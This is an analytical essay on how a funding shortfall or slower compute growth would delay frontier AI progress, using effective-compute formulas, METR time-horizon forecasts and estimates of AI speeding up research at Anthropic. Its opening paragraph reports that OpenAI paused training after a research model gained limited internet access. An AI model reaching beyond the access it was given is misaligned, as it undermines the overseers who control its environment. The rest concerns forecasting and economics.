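OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause, which OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November, was not caused by a lack of money. At $50 billion a year, eleven days of compute costs OpenAI about $1.5 billion, most of which it presumably still owed. It could use the idle machines for other research or for customers, then resume training once it had improved its safeguards.

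A funding shortage would leave a lab with fewer new machines, and its effects would last much longer than those of a pause in training, which leaves existing machines idle. OpenAI could restart a paused run in days, but it could take a year or more to make up for data centers that were never started. A pause can also delay a model's release and reduce revenue, so a lab that pauses for safety reasons could find it harder to raise money afterward.

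Outsiders may find it difficult to tell why a lab has cut its training. Published figures on compute allocation would help, but a smaller share for R&D could reflect either a lack of money or a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if labs agree to slow frontier development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. Orders for new machines are a better clue. If a lab stopped a training run but kept signing leases and taking delivery of chips, it probably wasn't short of money. If it stopped the run and gave up future capacity while prices for its models held steady and customers were waiting, it probably could not raise the money.

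## How much would slower compute growth slow AI progress?

A lab that got half the compute it had planned for would probably release its best models a few months late. If the shortage widened every year, some advances could come several years late. AI now does much of the research at the leading labs and could make up part of the loss, but the best evidence for this comes from a lab whose compute was still growing quickly.

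### How compute makes models better

Compute improves AI models in two main ways. A larger training run usually produces a more capable model, even with the same method. Compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which help them find better algorithms, meaning everything about how a lab designs and trains a model, including its choice of data. Better algorithms then get more out of every chip in the next run. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, more compute for training and inference is the fundamental driver of AI progress, though algorithms and data matter too.

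*Effective compute* combines the two routes:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a lab needs to reach a given capability than it would have needed in an earlier year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that matching OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, an average gain of about 2.5-fold a year. If a lab also quadruples its training compute each year, the two gains multiply, and its effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

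The gain from algorithms could be quite different from 2.5-fold, because outsiders can only estimate how much compute most models since 2024 have taken. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold a year for pre-training, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole training process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of 4-fold and 5-fold, but the wider of its two ranges runs from no gain to 10-fold.

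### From a shortage to a delay

If a lab has less compute than it planned, it falls behind by

delay in years = ln(planned compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. As an illustration, suppose a lab gets half the compute it planned and *g* is 10. The delay is

ln 2 ÷ ln 10 = 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months

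This is much shorter than the 11 months that the lab in the earlier budget example needed to reach its planned compute. That lab's compute grew only 2.1-fold a year. If its algorithms also improved 2.5-fold a year, its effective compute would grow 5.25-fold a year and reach the planned level in about five months.

The delay gets longer if the shortage widens each year or if the lab cuts experiments, because its algorithms then improve more slowly. The table starts from the same plan, in which each year compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve 2.5-fold.

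| What happens | Behind plan after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is half the plan in the first year, then grows fourfold a year again | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Compute only doubles each year | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 10.8 months |
| Compute only doubles, and algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

In the last row, the lab takes three years to make the progress it had planned to make in 18 months. If it continued at that pace, the model due in the third year would arrive in the sixth, three years late, even though the lab was only 18 months behind its plan after three years.

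The funding squeeze in the construction example would cause a much smaller shortage. Halving construction starts for a year from July 2027 would remove perhaps 15% to 20% of the computing power due to come online from 2027 to 2029. If all labs lost the same share, they would fall about one month behind, or two months if their algorithms also improved more slowly. OpenAI could lose a larger share than other labs.

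### A forecast of slower progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

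Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out by how much. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The function *F* turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments.

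If *E* stopped growing, researchers would keep finding improvements, but more slowly relative to what they already had. The growth rate of *A* eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take months rather than years while compute is growing fast. They also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's R&D compute. Since compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

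Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the relationship between training compute and time horizon well across about four orders of magnitude. On that slope, ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the time horizon. The gains leveled off a little for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

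The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate, and that spending after 2030 grows at the same rate as in the projection's final year. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterward.

With this slowdown, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. A model that completes week-long tasks half the time is delayed by only two years in the main forecast, but by seven in a version where each increase in compute helps less than the one before.

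OpenAI's spending plans have changed since then, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. The scenario is still useful here because its slowdown begins at about the time a 2027 funding squeeze would start to reduce the supply of data centers.

### Why the assumption about research matters

The long delays come largely from the second equation, in which better algorithms depend only on compute for experiments and not on researchers. A shortage of compute therefore slows both routes to progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AIs that do research keep accelerating progress without more chips.

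In a version of the analysis that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff is assumed to grow only 1.6-fold a year.

Research labor would be much larger if AI systems counted as researchers. Suppose compute growth slowed from 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. By the same equation, research labor would have to grow nearly sixfold a year to keep time horizons on trend. A lab couldn't hire people that fast, but it might be able to add AI researchers that fast for a while.

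Progress since 2024 is also evidence against strict proportionality between compute growth and AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, reports that time horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from 3.3-fold before, although compute growth had not sped up. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which labs expanded quickly from a small share of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly finds that progress became two to three times as fast on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

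A new method like this can make progress faster than compute growth alone would for a year or two. The essay forecast that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, because once reinforcement learning uses a large share of a lab's machines, expanding it further requires more machines. The proportional model is probably a better guide to a five-year shortage than to a one-year shortage.

### Do better algorithms need bigger runs?

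A lab that cannot afford larger runs might also get less out of the algorithms it already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements tested in the 2025 paper explained less than a tenfold gain at small scale.

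Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more as runs get larger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target that took more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the largest runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Their largest test model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the extrapolation covers a very wide range. It also stops before labs began relying on reinforcement learning for reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers the same possibility but had too little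 data to test it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a related estimate that pre-training algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for frontier runs. In an extreme case, if a lab's training compute stopped growing and its algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would need almost six years to make the tenfold gain it had planned to make in one year. A funding squeeze is unlikely to stop compute growth altogether, but the example shows why slower growth could delay progress by more than the simple delay formula implies. Small labs would suffer most if the best new ideas worked only in very large runs.

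### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect shorter delays is that AI may already be speeding up research enough to offset slower spending. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though the labs give it free access to their models.

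The published part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

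The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. But its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, in which case the higher figure could be right.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks,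 which would be the most useful for judging the effect of a funding squeeze.

If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Training compute grows no faster than before, so all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If algorithms normally provide a share *s* of progress, they must improve faster by a factor of

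(1 + *s*) ÷ *s*

*My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60% to 80%, which gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need experiments to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If only labor increases, it has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because the easiest ideas get used up faster. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

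### A superhuman researcher in 2027?

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

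Their methods give different dates. Extrapolating how good AI is at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster staff say they work gives the middle of 2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

These dates warrant caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were only slightly earlier than before. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They have not settled on why the model was wrong, so a new forecast from it deserves less trust than METR's measurement.

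If they are right, a funding squeeze in 2027 would come too late to prevent this milestone. Labs would already have the chips they needed, because most of the data centers left unbuilt would have opened in 2028 and 2029. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A lab with such a system would probably find investors even in a difficult market.

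### Ideas or experiments?

A lab can replace some of its missing compute with more AI labor if its research is limited by a lack of ideas. If the limit is how many experiments the lab can run, the extra AI researchers will mostly wait for compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute in AI research, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labor could easily replace compute. The second accounted for the growing size of the experiments a frontier lab needs, and in that model labor could hardly replace compute. They had little data on research compute and wages, so neither result settles the question.

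Small experiments would help a lab with few machines if they reliably predicted what works in large training runs. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, but some ideas may work at small scale and fail at the frontier. Training runs can also take three months or more, which limits how fast a lab can learn from each new model, no matter how many AI researchers it has.

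Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. For that to happen in their model, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is not yet enough, but that the effect is getting stronger. They published this estimate in September, before METR's assessment, so the true figure may already be higher.

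The next table shows how much the answer matters. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of progress in the earlier example, so that effective compute grows 100-fold a year instead of 10-fold. Training compute still grows fourfold a year, while algorithms improve 25-fold. A squeeze then leaves the lab with half the compute it had planned for training and half of what it had planned for experiments.

| How research depends on experiments | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | Pace compared with before AI helped | Behind plan after one year |
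|---|---|---|---|---|
| No squeeze | 25-fold | 100-fold | 2.0 times | None |
| Extra experiments add nothing | 25-fold | 50-fold | 1.7 times | 1.8 months |
| Labor and experiments matter equally | 9.7-fold | 19-fold | 1.3 times | 4.3 months |
| Experiments set the limit | 5-fold | 10-fold | The same | 6 months |

In the middle case, which uses Cotra's assumption, the lab still progresses faster than it did before AI helped, but it loses most of the gain. If experiments limit progress, the lab loses the entire gain.

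The last case looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, because AI could hardly have sped up the company's research if experiments had always been the bottleneck. But Anthropic's R&D compute has also been growing quickly, and Tadepalli attributes much of the company's acceleration to that growth. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, though a lab can also speed up its research by giving each researcher more compute for experiments. AI systems that do research also need compute to run, so a funding squeeze would reduce the supply of research labor too.

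An outcome close to the middle case therefore seems most likely. A lab with half its planned compute would still benefit from AI research, but it would probably fall three to six months behind in the first year.

Faster research could also bring in money to replace what investors withheld. Better models attract customers, and a lab can spend the extra revenue on compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel and estimates that frontier companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue growth has since slowed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so labs could not count on revenue alone to replace the lost investment.

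### Why cheaper AI can hide a slower frontier

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster than that average. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

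These figures show how cheaply a company can repeat something that AI can already do, not how quickly the best models are gaining new abilities. For example, if the best score on a test stayed at 80% for two years, the cost of achieving that score could still fall 13-fold each year, making it 169 times lower by the end.

It is also easier to catch up with the best models than to build them, because a lab can train a small model on a large model's answers once somebody has paid for the large one. Better chips, more efficient software and lower profit margins also reduce prices without making any model more capable.

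Prices for existing abilities would therefore probably keep falling during a funding squeeze. A chip shortage that raised rental prices by 50% would cancel only about two months of a 13-fold yearly decline. But cheaper inference depends partly on new chips and new research, so the decline could slow if the squeeze lasted. In a glut, chips would be cheaper to rent, and prices for existing abilities could fall even faster.

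Most people would notice a slowdown at the frontier late, if at all. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If the frontier slowed in 2028, these models would still have up to a year of earlier progress to catch up on. Someone using AI to write emails or summarise documents would see cheap models keep improving during that time.

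Companies that run AI agents on long tasks would notice sooner. They need the newest models and a lot of inference, so they would face higher prices or tighter usage limits while labs were short of computing power.

Lower prices also help little with work that even the best models do badly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Anyone waiting for AI that can do such work would face the full delay in frontier progress.
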